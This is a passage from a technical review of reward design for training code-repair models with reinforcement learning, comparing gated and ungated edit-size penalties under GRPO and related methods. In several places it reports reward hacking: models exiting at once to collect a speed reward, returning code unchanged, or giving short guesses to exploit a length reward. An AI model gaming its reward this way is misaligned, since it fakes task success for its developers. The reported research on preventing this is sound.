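The model that Zhong and colleagues trained fits the prediction best, since it left the code unchanged in about a fifth of its answers. However, that figure describes the finished model, so it doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from training. The reward also gave a lot of credit for tests that already passed, which could lead a model to change nothing even without a size penalty. The network that Gupta and colleagues trained in 2018 stalled under an ungated edit penalty and recovered when they removed it, but it kept making a few edits per program.

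Coding agents can also fail to submit a patch when there is no size penalty. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a run in which the reward was 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise. About 20% of the agent's attempts ran out of tokens or turns before it submitted anything. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. The researchers blame repeated checking and overly strict tests that the agent wrote for itself. This agent did too much work before submitting, whereas a size penalty would probably make an agent do too little.

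Ma and colleagues deducted 1.5 from any episode without a submission. They feared that a model whose attempts mostly scored near zero might settle on submitting nothing, though they had not seen this happen. On three sets of proof tasks kept out of training, the untrained model submitted nothing in 2% to 13% of episodes, and the trained model always submitted something.

Direct evidence is scarce, likely in part because recent experiments have mostly avoided the conditions that risk collapse. Zhu et al. and Ke et al. both gated their penalties and used small repair tasks that the models could often solve. The lack of reported collapses is therefore weak evidence that an ungated penalty is safe on hard tasks.

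### Teaching a model to leave correct code alone

Changing nothing is the right response when the code has no bug. Models trained only on buggy programs rarely get a chance to learn this, because every training task has something to fix. When Zhan and colleagues asked models to fix 1,512 correct programs, the 4-billion-parameter model returned 30.6% of them unchanged before training and only 19.3% after training on test results alone.

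They then tried to train the model directly to leave correct code alone. They added 1,055 correct programs to their 5,274 buggy ones, about 20% more, with the same prompt and no hint that the code might be correct. The reward for buggy programs depended only on the tests, while the reward for correct programs combined the test result with a penalty on the number of changed lines, so the best answer for those was to return the code unchanged.

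| Model and training | Pass rate on buggy code | Mean edited lines on buggy code | Correct programs returned unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 36.5% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B, buggy programs only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B, correct programs added | 50.6% | 3.8 | 73.7% | 7.9% |
| 9B, untrained | 41.2% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| 9B, buggy programs only | 63.9% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
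| 9B, correct programs added | 61.3% | 5.9 | 71.8% | 7.9% |

The 4B model returned almost three quarters of the correct programs unchanged and broke fewer than half as many as before. What it learned on correct code carried over to buggy programs, where its edits shrank from 13.8 lines to 3.8 even though the reward for those programs contained no size penalty.

In exchange, the pass rate on buggy code was 4.5 points lower for the 4B model and 2.6 points lower for the 9B model. The 9B loss is hard to distinguish from chance, since the standard deviation between runs was 1.9 points for another of Zhan and colleagues' methods at that size. Both models still passed far more tasks than before training.

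The recall results suggest that the lost passes were not mainly bugs the models had learned to leave alone. To calculate recall, Zhan and colleagues inserted the model's edit for each fault into an otherwise correct program and measured the share of faults repaired. An unchanged answer repairs nothing, so widespread abstention should lower recall. Adding the correct programs instead raised it from 60.1% to 66.0% at 4B and from 68.4% to 71.1% at 9B. The models seem to have repaired more of the original faults even though fewer of their programs passed every test. The results do not report how often the models returned buggy code unchanged, however, and the recall averages could hide some extra abstention on the hardest bugs.

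Models do not always need such training to leave correct code unchanged. When Zhan and colleagues prompted the untrained 4B model to check for a bug and return the code unchanged if it found none, it returned 68.3% of the correct programs unchanged. This is close to the 73.7% achieved by training on correct programs and using the ordinary prompt.

Their main method, which rewards edits for repairing faults precisely, also made models more likely to leave correct programs unchanged, even though training included no correct programs. The 9B model trained this way considered many more possible bugs than the untrained one, and was more likely to leave a correct program alone after considering many of them. But it also used its entire thinking allowance on 99% of the correct programs. When any of the trained models stopped thinking early and with confidence, it edited the program 85% to 99% of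 the time. So an unchanged answer may sometimes mean the model used up its thinking allowance before settling on a fault, which could happen just as easily when a program has a bug that is hard to find.

### How GitHub's editing model rewards "no edit"

The GitHub Copilot model suggests changes while a developer types. Making no suggestion is often right here because the developer hasn't asked for a repair, and an unwanted suggestion interrupts their work. The reward is always 0 or 1, and a second language model does most of the grading.

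When the reference answer is to make no edit, a model gets 1 for suggesting nothing and 0 for suggesting an edit. When the reference does contain an edit, a model that suggests nothing can still earn the full reward. A separate grader scores how reasonable it was to suggest nothing, and the passing score is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for a suggested edit. The developers chose this lenient standard because they found that tolerating abstention in ambiguous cases produced models that performed better with users.

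This could easily produce a model that rarely suggests anything, but the rest of the training counteracts that. Only 20.9% of the examples in the first phase of reinforcement learning had "no edit" as the reference. The developers also excluded tasks on which the model's pass rate fell below a minimum of 20% to 50%, depending on the type of data. Tasks on which all eight sampled answers fail therefore never affect the model, and those are the tasks on which an ungated size penalty is most dangerous.

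On a set of recorded editing sessions, the first version of the model made no suggestion 55.5% of the time and the later version 47.1%. These figures do not apply directly to bug repair, where someone usually knows that a bug exists and a failing test may prove it. For that task, making it easier for the model to abstain would be hard to justify unless some of the programs were correct.

### Spotting collapse in the results

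Researchers often measure edit size only on repairs that pass, since the size of a failed edit means little. This average can improve while a model gives up on hard tasks. Imagine a test set with 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks passed, at 2 lines each | 50 | 60 |
| Hard tasks passed, at 12 lines each | 10 | 0 |
| Hard tasks returned unchanged | 0 | 30 |
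| Overall pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Mean size of passing repairs | 3.7 lines | 2.0 lines |

The model no longer attempts any hard tasks, yet training looks like a clear success because the pass rate is the same and the mean edit is almost half as long. Averaging edit length over all answers does not reveal the problem, because each empty edit counts as zero and lowers the mean further.

The missing number is the share of buggy programs that the model returns unchanged, split by how often it could solve them before training. Comparing this with the share of correct programs it returns unchanged shows whether the model can tell the two apart. The GitHub model's developers used a similar comparison. They took how often a new version made no suggestion where users had rejected an earlier one, and divided it by how often it made none where users had accepted one. The ratio rose from 1.59 before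 reinforcement learning to 2.23 at the end of the first phase, so the model had become more selective about when to make no suggestion.

A high rate of empty patches doesn't prove that the model chose to do nothing, either. Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT*, gave coding agents a new way to read and edit files. Instead of matching exact strings of text, an agent could name the function or class it wanted to change. They tested it without any further training on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

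| Model | Empty patches, old → new tools | Pass rate, old → new tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 35 → 6 | 60.4% → 62.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 233 → 36 | 19.6% → 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 179 → 138 | 13.2% → 13.0% |

With the old tools, GPT-5-nano submitted an empty patch on almost half the tasks, mostly because of problems such as repeated invalid edits. Its pass rate doubled with better tools. Qwen3-8B also produced fewer empty patches but did not solve more tasks, which Kim and colleagues attributed to weak reasoning.

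Tool failures can also contribute to the collapse. Under an ungated penalty, an agent whose edit fails to apply has changed nothing, so it receives no size penalty. If every other answer in the group also fails the tests, GRPO reinforces the broken edit command as strongly as it would a deliberate decision to leave the code alone. Logging failed edit commands separately from deliberate empty edits would let developers see which of the two their training is reinforcing.

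## Should the penalty apply only when the tests pass?

An ungated penalty can reinforce a failed answer just because it is small, and a gate removes that risk. A gate on each answer charges the penalty only if that answer passes. A gate on the whole group charges it only if a large enough share of the sampled answers pass. Here is the group of four answers to the pricing task again, with λ = 0.1 and edit cost as the measure:

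| Answer | No gate | Gate on each answer | Gate on the group, at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Bulky fix | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Edit to the wrong line | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Code returned unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a gate, unchanged code scores higher than an attempted repair that edits the wrong line. Either gate gives the two the same score. The group gate also gives both working repairs the same score, because only half of this group passes.

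A designer can also multiply the test score by a size score that shrinks as the edit grows. If the test score is always 1 or 0, this is equivalent to a gate on each answer, because a failing answer scores 0 whatever its size. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows this equivalence for penalties on answer length. The two designs differ only when the tests give partial credit. An answer that earns half credit then bears half of the size penalty, so multiplication works as a soft gate.

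### Why a smaller coefficient is no substitute

Lowering the coefficient looks simpler than applying the penalty only when the tests pass, but it may not protect the pass rate, because GRPO's standardisation cancels the coefficient when every answer in a group fails. The clearest experiments on this use rewards for speed and short answers, not small edits.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3 models to write programs that pass tests, and added a second reward for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds. No correct program in their collection was that fast. The easy way to earn the second reward was to exit at once, which is a close relative of the empty edit. The table gives the share of tasks solved by at least one of four sampled programs, and the share of programs that exited within the limit:

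| Reward | 1.7B: solved | 1.7B: exited at once | 4B: solved | 4B: exited at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 32.5% | 31.8% | 59.3% | 25.5% |
| Tests plus speed | 0.0% | 98.4% | 10.8% | 91.4% |
| Speed credit only if the tests pass | 33.5% | 31.0% | 58.5% | 27.7% |

The sum in the second row weighted both rewards equally, so a smaller weight might have done better. The same researchers tested this on mathematics problems by also rewarding answers under 200 tokens. Even with a weight of 0.1 on brevity and 0.9 on correctness, the 4B model solved only 21.3% of problems, against 63.4% when they rewarded correctness alone. With the gate it solved 58.1%, and its answers were 44% shorter than after correctness-only training. In another test, which rewarded negative final answers, a weight of 0.1 was safe for the 4B model but ruined the 1.7B model, so a weight that works for one model may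 fail for another.

A gate can also be too strict. Li, Woo and colleagues tried a rule that gave credit only to answers that were both correct and short. A long correct answer then scored the same as a wrong one, and the 4B model ended up giving nine-token guesses and solved only 21.9% of problems. Zhu and colleagues' reward has a milder version of this weakness, since it scores a working repair below a failure if the excess is large enough.

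A gate makes the coefficient easier to use. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, cutting the weight of that reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition benchmark, by less than half a point. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, lowering its weight made overlong answers steadily more common.

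However, the gate did not clearly improve accuracy under ordinary GRPO. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% on AIME but fell by about one percentage point on three of the four other benchmarks.

### How EA-GRPO combines two gates

Ke and colleagues call their method Edit-Aware GRPO, or EA-GRPO. It uses a gate on the group and a gate on each answer. For each buggy program, training goes through these steps:

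1. Sample eight repairs and run the tests on each.
2. Calculate the share that pass. If it is below a threshold α, give each pass 1 and each failure 0, and ignore edit size.
3. If the share reaches α, take the edit cost of each passing repair, subtract the mean for the passing repairs, and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Put the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This gives the penalty P, which is 0.5 for a repair of average size.
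5. Give each passing repair 1 − βP, where β is the penalty coefficient, and each failure 0.
6. Convert the rewards to advantages as in ordinary GRPO.

With eight samples, α = 0.8 requires seven passes, because six out of eight is only 75%. Suppose seven repairs of the five-line pricing function pass:

| Repairs | Edit cost | Standardised cost | Penalty P | Reward at β = 0.05 | Reward at β = 0.25 |
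|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.2 | −0.84 | 0.30 | 0.985 | 0.925 |
| Two | 0.4 | −0.11 | 0.47 | 0.976 | 0.882 |
| One | 0.6 | +0.63 | 0.65 | 0.967 | 0.837 |
| One | 1.0 | +2.11 | 0.89 | 0.955 | 0.777 |
| One failure | any | – | – | 0 | 0 |

P never reaches 1, so every passing repair scores more than 1 − β. If β is at most 1, a passing repair of any size scores higher than a failure, so the reward has no break-even size.

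The penalty depends only on how a repair compares with the other passing repairs of the same program. Dividing every edit's size by the program's length doesn't change the penalty, because step 3 cancels the division. Subtracting the size of the known minimal fix doesn't change it either, so EA-GRPO needs no reference fix during training. This would help in repositories where nobody knows the smallest fix.

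Relative scoring also has drawbacks. If the model halved the size of every edit, its rewards would stay the same. Small differences can count as much as large ones. If six repairs each change one line and a seventh changes two, the seventh gets a penalty of about 0.92, the same as if it had changed 200 lines.

Li, Lou and colleagues tested an earlier method that applies the same formula to answer length. On MATH500, a fairly easy set of problems, its accuracy was 76.0% or 60.5%, depending on the coefficient, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. On the harder AIME problems, it matched GRPO at about 41%. They blame the drop on MATH500 on the formula's division by the standard deviation. Correct answers to easy problems tend to have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens can make a correct answer an outlier.

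EA-GRPO might be especially prone to this problem because its group gate selects the tasks that the model nearly always solves. A small β limits the damage in groups that contain a failure, but when all eight repairs pass, GRPO's standardisation cancels β.

### What EA-GRPO achieved

Ke and colleagues had each model create its own training bugs by prompting it to insert faults into correct programs. They generated 32 broken versions of each program and kept the four that differed most from one another. After removing versions that still passed the tests, they had 10,242 buggy Python programs and 11,200 in Verilog. The Python test set is HumanEval-Fix, a set of 164 functions with bugs that people inserted. For Verilog, they built a test set of 352 programs with bugs that a model inserted.

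Their main measure is fix_p@k. An answer counts as a success if it passes all tests and its edit cost is at most p times that of the reference fix. The value of fix_p@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers succeeds. If c of n samples succeed, the estimate is

fix_p@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 this is just c/n. So fix_1@1 is the correct-and-minimal share from the first section, and fix_2@1 allows edits up to twice the size of the reference fix. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with 20 samples per task:

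| Method | Python Pass@1 | Python fix_1@1 | Verilog Pass@1 | Verilog fix_1@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.28% | 60.67% | 57.36% | 36.70% |
| Untrained, asked for minimal changes | 87.23% | 66.52% | 57.07% | 38.00% |
| GRPO, tests only | 89.82% | 47.44% | 68.37% | 8.49% |
| EA-GRPO | 91.19% | 81.62% | 68.66% | 68.11% |

EA-GRPO kept the higher pass rate that came from training to pass tests and removed most of the over-editing. In one example, a function rounded halves in the wrong direction. The model trained only to pass tests rewrote the whole function and introduced new errors, while the EA-GRPO model replaced the two faulty lines. The smaller edits also sped up a system that guesses the output by copying the input, from 24.3 to 28.2 tokens per second on Verilog.

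On Verilog, 99% of the passing repairs were no larger than the reference, which is almost too good. The training and test bugs both came from prompting models to break programs from the same collection, so the model may partly have learned to undo that kind of damage. On Python, where people inserted the test bugs, the figure was 90%.

The skill carried over between languages. After training on Python with tests alone, the model's Verilog pass rate fell from 57.1% to 48.8%. With EA-GRPO, the Verilog pass rate stayed stable and fix_1@1 rose. However, EA-GRPO lowered the pass rate by a few points for the two smaller Qwen models that Zhan and colleagues trained.

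### Does the group gate add anything?

Ke and colleagues trained the 7B model on Python with different values of α and β. Setting α to 0 applies the penalty to passing repairs in every group, which leaves only the gate on each answer. Setting α to 1.1 turns the penalty off, because no group can reach that share.

| α | β | Pass@1 | fix_1@1 | fix_2@1 | Share of passing repairs that are minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
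| 0 | 0.05 | 90.73% | 81.74% | 88.93% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.06% | 80.27% | 84.09% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.19% | 81.62% | 89.54% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.78% | 77.93% | 86.62% | 88% |
| 1.1 | none | 89.82% | 47.44% | 60.88% | 53% |

At β = 0.05, removing the group gate lowered the pass rate by 0.46 points, less than one of the 164 tasks, and slightly raised fix_1@1. The group gate therefore seems to add little when β is small, and the gate on each answer may be enough.

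Ke and colleagues conclude that a low α makes the model neglect correctness. The α = 0 run doesn't support this, since its pass rate was higher than with tests alone. The α = 0.5 run's pass rate was almost five points lower than with tests alone, but its β was four times that of the α = 0 run. Only two comparisons in the table change one setting at a time. One compares α = 0 with α = 0.8 at β = 0.05. The other raises β from 0.05 to 0.25 at α = 0.8, which lowered the pass rate by 2.4 points and did not make the passing repairs any more precise.

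The reward arithmetic may explain why the group gate made so little difference. If at least one of eight answers fails, the group's mean reward is at most 0.875. At β = 0.05, every passing repair scores above 0.95, so GRPO reinforces all of them, whatever their size. A large passing repair can get a negative advantage only when all eight answers pass, and a gate at 0.8 still allows the penalty in those groups.

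A gate at 0.8 switches the penalty off in groups with six passes or fewer. Without the gate, a passing repair in such a group would fall below the mean only if β were above about 0.46, and Ke and colleagues tried nothing above 0.25. At those values, the group gate could change how strongly GRPO reinforced a working repair but not whether it did. A run with α = 0 and a large β would test the gate properly.

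Even a gated penalty can lower the pass rate if β is large enough. Suppose one style of repair passes 85% of the time with an average penalty of 0.3, and another passes 90% of the time with an average penalty of 0.7. At β = 0.2, the first has an average reward of 0.85 × 0.94 = 0.80 and the second 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.77, so the style that fails more often gets the higher reward. At β = 0.05 the order reverses, with 0.84 against 0.87. This could partly explain why the run with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 ended with a lower pass rate than the untrained model, though with only one result per setting, chance could also have contributed.

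The threshold does decide which tasks put pressure on edit size:

| Chance that one repair passes | Groups that reach α = 0.5 | Groups that reach α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 64% | 4% |
| 80% | 99% | 50% |
| 95% | nearly all | 94% |

A high threshold means that a weak model is rarely penalized. This may be why EA-GRPO helped the 3B model less on Verilog, where that model passed 52.6% of the time. Its fix_1@1 was 37.4%, twice the 18.6% from training on tests alone but only slightly above the untrained model's 34.1%. The 7B model passed 68.7% of the time on Verilog and solved mostly the same tasks every time, so more of its groups would have reached the threshold. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the best α and β depend on the dataset's difficulty, and they offer no automatic way to choose them.

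### Multiplying the scores when tests give partial credit

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong and colleagues multiply a graded test score by a size score. For each Rust function that a pull request changed, a language model wrote its own version of the old function. The model under study then had to apply the developer's change to that version. They trained on 355 such tasks and tested on 1,881 from other repositories, with code by five models.

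The size score falls as x, the size of the model's edit divided by the size of the developer's, grows. Because the size measure multiplies changed characters by changed lines, doubling both makes x almost 4, not 2. Suppose the developer changed 199 characters across nine lines:

| Model's answer | Test score | x | Size score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same size as the developer's edit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
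| Correct, twice the characters on as many lines | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correct, twice the characters and twice the lines | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same size, compiles and breaks nothing, but fixes nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Unchanged code that compiles | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Unchanged code that does not compile | 0 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues describe no special score for unchanged code, so it can earn more than a correct edit that is twice as long and touches twice as many lines. This happens because the test score gives credit for what the old code already did. Giving unchanged code a test score of 0, as in the scheme Ma and colleagues used, would prevent this.

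The leak does not reward unchanged code on every task. A pull request often changes the code around a function, and the old version may then no longer compile. When the trained model returned code unchanged, only about a third of those answers compiled. But for code by four of the five authors, unchanged answers still compiled more often than the untrained model's edits. Returning the code unchanged could therefore be the better choice even though it usually earned no reward.

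The coefficient of 0.33 comes from Li, Lou and colleagues, who used it to compare an answer's length with its group's average. They picked the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length would almost always keep a non-negative advantage. This gave 0.33 for mathematics and code, but they used 0.00133 for chat. Zhong and colleagues kept 0.33 but compare edits with a developer's, and nobody has shown that this value suits edit size.

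Training Olmo 3 7B with this reward gave the following results. Relative edit size is 0 for the smallest edit that any of seven models made on a task and 1 for the largest.

| Author of the code | Relative edit size, before → after | Passed every test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 → 0.20 | 16.9% → 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 → 0.22 | 16.2% → 18.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.47 → 0.21 | 24.1% → 20.3% |
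| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.51 → 0.24 | 20.0% → 25.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 12.4% → 20.8% |

The pass rate fell only on code by Olmo 3 7B itself, by three of 79 tasks. The drop in edit size is partly misleading, because a fifth of the answers were unchanged and counted as edits of size 0. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that the model solved both before and after training. On those tasks, the mean edit shrank from 93 to 74 characters on code by Qwen3.5 and from 157 to 106 on code by GPT-OSS, but barely changed on code by Olmo 3.1, from 94 to 96. Successful edits shrank overall, but by much less than half.

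Zhong and colleagues did not train a version that adds the two scores, so their results can't show whether multiplying them helped. Zhan and colleagues compared the two approaches on single-line bugs, using edit precision in place of edit size:

| Reward for Qwen3.5-4B | Pass rate | Mean edited lines | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 30.0% |
| Tests × precision | 52.6% | 3.3 | 63.1% |
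| ⅔ tests + ⅓ precision | 52.3% | 2.6 | 69.0% |

Multiplying had no clear advantage, since the two pass rates differ by only 0.3 points. But precision is already gated, because edited lines earn credit only if they help to repair a fault. An empty or small, useless edit gains nothing from either reward, so the comparison doesn't show that an ungated size penalty would be equally harmless.

For graded scores, the best evidence for multiplying comes from work on answer length. Li, Lou and colleagues trained chat models with scores that could take any value from 0 to 1. When they applied the length penalty only above a threshold score, every threshold they tried gave worse results than training with no length penalty. Multiplying matched the results of training with no penalty and kept answers shorter. They think the hard threshold destabilised training because a tiny change in quality can switch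 the whole penalty on or off.

### When every answer fails

Applying the penalty only to answers that pass the tests stops a model from earning reward by making its failed edits smaller. But when every repair in a group fails, the model gets no signal about how to fix the bug.

If each of eight samples has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail in 66% of groups. Training on tests alone also gets no signal from these groups, so applying the penalty only when the tests pass doesn't make this problem worse.

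Sampling more repairs helps if the model can sometimes succeed. With 64 samples per task and the same 5% chance that each one passes, only about 4% of groups contain no passing repair, but sampling takes eight times as much compute. Partial credit for fixing some of the failing tests can also help.

Li, Woo and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified version of GRPO with three possible behaviours. With the gate, training always converges to the behaviour that pursues correctness, even if that behaviour starts out rare, as long as it has a nonzero chance of success. On a bug that the model never fixes, a gated reward doesn't train it to stop trying, but doesn't help it find the repair either.

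## How does comparing answers within a group change the weight?

An answer's advantage under GRPO depends on the mean and standard deviation of its group's rewards, so the same penalty coefficient can dominate training on some tasks and barely matter on others.

Take ten repairs scored by EA-GRPO's reward, in which a failure earns 0 and a passing repair earns 1 − βP, where P is its size penalty. Nine repairs pass, with penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The tenth either fails or passes with a penalty of 0.5. These are the resulting advantages:

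| Answer | One fails, β = 0.05 | One fails, β = 0.25 | All pass, any β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest repair (P = 0.1) | +0.40 | +0.70 | +1.63 |
| Average repair (P = 0.5) | +0.33 | +0.32 | 0 |
| Largest repair (P = 0.9) | +0.26 | −0.05 | −1.63 |
| Failure | −3.00 | −2.92 | – |

### When every repair passes

If all ten repairs pass, β cancels, just as the coefficient of an ungated penalty does when every answer fails:

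A = (mean penalty − P) / standard deviation of the penalties.

When every answer in this group passes, β = 0.05 and β = 0.25 produce the same update. The update is also strong, because the repairs then differ only in size. At β = 0.05, the advantages of the smallest and largest repairs are 3.27 apart when all the answers pass, compared with 0.14 when one fails.

All-pass groups become more common as the model improves. In groups of eight, a model that fixes a bug 80% of the time produces an all-pass group 17% of the time, and one that fixes it 95% of the time does so 66% of the time. The pressure towards small edits can therefore grow during training while β stays the same, at least until the repairs become identical.

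In the main experiments of Ke and colleagues, the value of β mattered only in groups with exactly one failure, because their group gate limited the penalty to groups with seven or eight passes and β cancels when all eight pass. That may be why raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 did not make the passing repairs more precise.

Zhan and colleagues similarly found that results changed little over most of the range of weights they tried for an edit score, which combines edit precision with the share of faults repaired. Raising the score's weight from 0 to 1/6 increased precision from 33.4% to 63.6%, but between 1/6 and 5/6, none of their three measures, including the pass rate, moved by more than 2.5 points. Cancellation is probably only part of the reason. The score also tends to be higher for repairs that pass, so weighting it heavily is less risky than weighting raw edit size heavily.

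An experiment on reasoning length may show cancellation in an extreme case. Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. When every answer in a group was right, they penalised longer reasoning with a coefficient of 0.0001. When some were wrong, they rewarded longer reasoning among the right answers with a coefficient of 0.1, a thousand times larger. Reasoning still became 53% shorter, while accuracy went from 49.7% to 50.1%. Standardisation would explain how such a small penalty outweighed the reward, but they did not test this, and training for correctness may also have shortened the reasoning.

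### When a working repair is pushed down

If one of the ten repairs fails, β matters again. At β = 0.05, the group's mean reward is 0.9 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.8775, which is below the reward of every passing repair. At β = 0.25, the mean is 0.9 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.7875, so a passing repair with a penalty above 0.85 scores below the mean. GRPO then makes such a repair less likely, even though it fixes the bug.

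In general, if a share p of the group passes, a passing repair gets a negative advantage when

P > (1 − p)/β + p × (mean penalty of the passing repairs).

The fewer failures there are, the easier it is to cross this threshold. With a single failure and a mean penalty of 0.5, the thresholds at β = 0.25 are:

| Group size | Penalty above which a pass is pushed down |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
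| 16 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.61 |

At β = 0.05, no passing repair can cross the threshold in a group of fewer than 40 answers. A coefficient that is safe in small groups may therefore lower the probability of working repairs when a developer samples more answers per task.

This could be one reason why a high β lowers the pass rate, but that is an inference, and it doesn't explain the losses that Ke and colleagues saw. In their groups of eight at β = 0.25, the most extreme case is six passing repairs of one size and a larger seventh. The larger repair has a penalty of 0.92 and an advantage of about −0.005, which is practically zero. Their lowest pass rate came at β = 0.2, where no mixed group could give a passing repair a negative advantage.

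When every answer in a group passes the tests, some of these working repairs still get negative advantages at any β, unless all the repairs are the same size. This is less worrying because the answers that gain from it also pass.

The same problem can arise with penalties on answer length. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers, three of which are right and have lengths of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. After the length penalty, the right answers receive rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and the wrong ones receive 0. The mean reward is 0.255, so the longest right answer falls below it and its advantage drops from +1 to −0.17. The published −0.17 comes from the unrounded rewards, while the rounded ones shown here give −0.18.

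This example uses EA-GRPO's penalty formula with a coefficient of 1, which is unusually high. Because half the answers in the group fail, the longest correct answer's advantage turns negative only when the coefficient exceeds about 0.9. Li, Chen and colleagues used 0.4 or less when they trained models with this formula.

A second example is more realistic, with eight correct answers out of ten and settings based on earlier papers. All six reward designs checked gave at least one correct answer a negative advantage. The effect was tiny for the formula that EA-GRPO also uses, which gave the longest correct answer an advantage of −0.02. Another design, which compares each answer with the shortest correct answer found so far, gave negative advantages to six of the eight.

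The paper's solution, DRPO, compares right answers only with one another. Each gets a positive weight, which is smaller for longer answers, and training makes all the right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. With DRPO's middle setting and a limit of 8,000 tokens, the three right answers in the first example would get weights of about 1.49, 1.09 and 0.43.

DRPO halved the length of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens, while accuracy fell by 2.6%. The formula that EA-GRPO also uses cut length by 38% and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. Each result is relative to the same method trained without a length reward. DRPO also replaces GRPO's objective, so the difference can't be attributed to negative advantages alone.

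Pushing down high-scoring answers is not always harmful. In *GAPO*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained nine models to predict programmers' edits, with a reward for matching the edit the programmer made. To limit the influence of outliers, they replaced the group's mean reward with the median of its most tightly clustered rewards. When most answers score well, this raises the baseline and gives more of them negative advantages. Exact-match accuracy was still 0.5 to 4.4 points higher than with GRPO for all nine models. However, some of the answers pushed down were probably near misses, whereas a bulky repair that passes has solved the task.

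### Limiting the coefficient in each group

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, calculate a separate coefficient for each group, so that no right answer gets a negative advantage. They use it to shorten reasoning, but the algebra also works for edits. Suppose a failure earns 0 and a passing repair earns 1 − λs. The largest passing repair stays at or above the group's mean if

1 − λ × (largest s) ≥ p − λ × (mean s),

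where p is the share that pass and the mean covers the whole group, with failures counted as 0. Rearranging gives the limit:

λ ≤ (1 − p) / (largest s − mean s).

For the group of ten with one failure, the largest penalty is 0.9 and the mean is 0.45, so the limit on the weight is 0.1/(0.9 − 0.45) = 0.22. The largest repair therefore had a positive advantage at a weight of 0.05 and a negative one at 0.25.

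Hu and colleagues set λ exactly at the limit. When every answer is right, the limit is 0, so the penalty disappears and the model learns nothing from the group. In code repair, this would remove the penalty on edit size from the tasks the model always solves, where smaller edits are least likely to lower the pass rate. EA-GRPO instead concentrates the penalty on those tasks.

On hard tasks, the limit can be too high. If only two of the ten repairs pass, with sizes of 0.1 and 0.9, λ can be as high as 1. At that value, the larger repair earns 0.1, which is also the group's mean, so training doesn't reinforce it even though it is one of only two successes. Hu and colleagues reduce this effect by penalising only answers longer than the length they estimate to be most accurate.

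In the paper's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 60.7% before training, 61.9% after training with the adjustable coefficient, and 57.5% after training with a fixed one. The fixed coefficient also produced much shorter answers (3,644 tokens against 5,169), so stronger pressure to be brief may explain some of the lost accuracy.

Another approach is to centre the penalty so that it averages zero among the right answers. Ning and colleagues did this so that a group's total reward could rise only if more answers were right. They still found that the penalty by itself could make the model trade accuracy for shorter reasoning.

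Centring seems to have so little effect because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean. When every answer passes, centring therefore changes nothing. In the group of ten with one failure, at β = 0.25, it only raises the threshold for a negative advantage from 0.85 to 0.90. A short answer also keeps its lead over a long one. In the previous section's comparison of two repair styles, the style with smaller edits and more failures receives more reward once β exceeds 0.13 without centring, or 0.14 with it.

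### Standardising each reward separately

In GDPO, Liu and colleagues standardise each reward separately within the group. They then multiply each standardised reward by its weight, add up the results and rescale the totals across the whole training batch.

The GDPO paper illustrates the difference with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward, GRPO gives the second an advantage of +0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it +0.71 for one and +1.41 for both, before the final rescaling.

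With GDPO, the weight on edit size no longer cancels in groups where every answer passes the tests. The test result adds 0 to each answer's advantage, and the standardised size penalty is multiplied by its weight. The final rescaling uses the same divisor for every group in the batch, so it can't cancel the weight group by group. By the published formula, the weight therefore changes how strongly such a group affects training, but not how its answers rank. Zhan and colleagues, who use GDPO, write that the weight makes no difference in these groups, but under the formula this is true only of the ranking.

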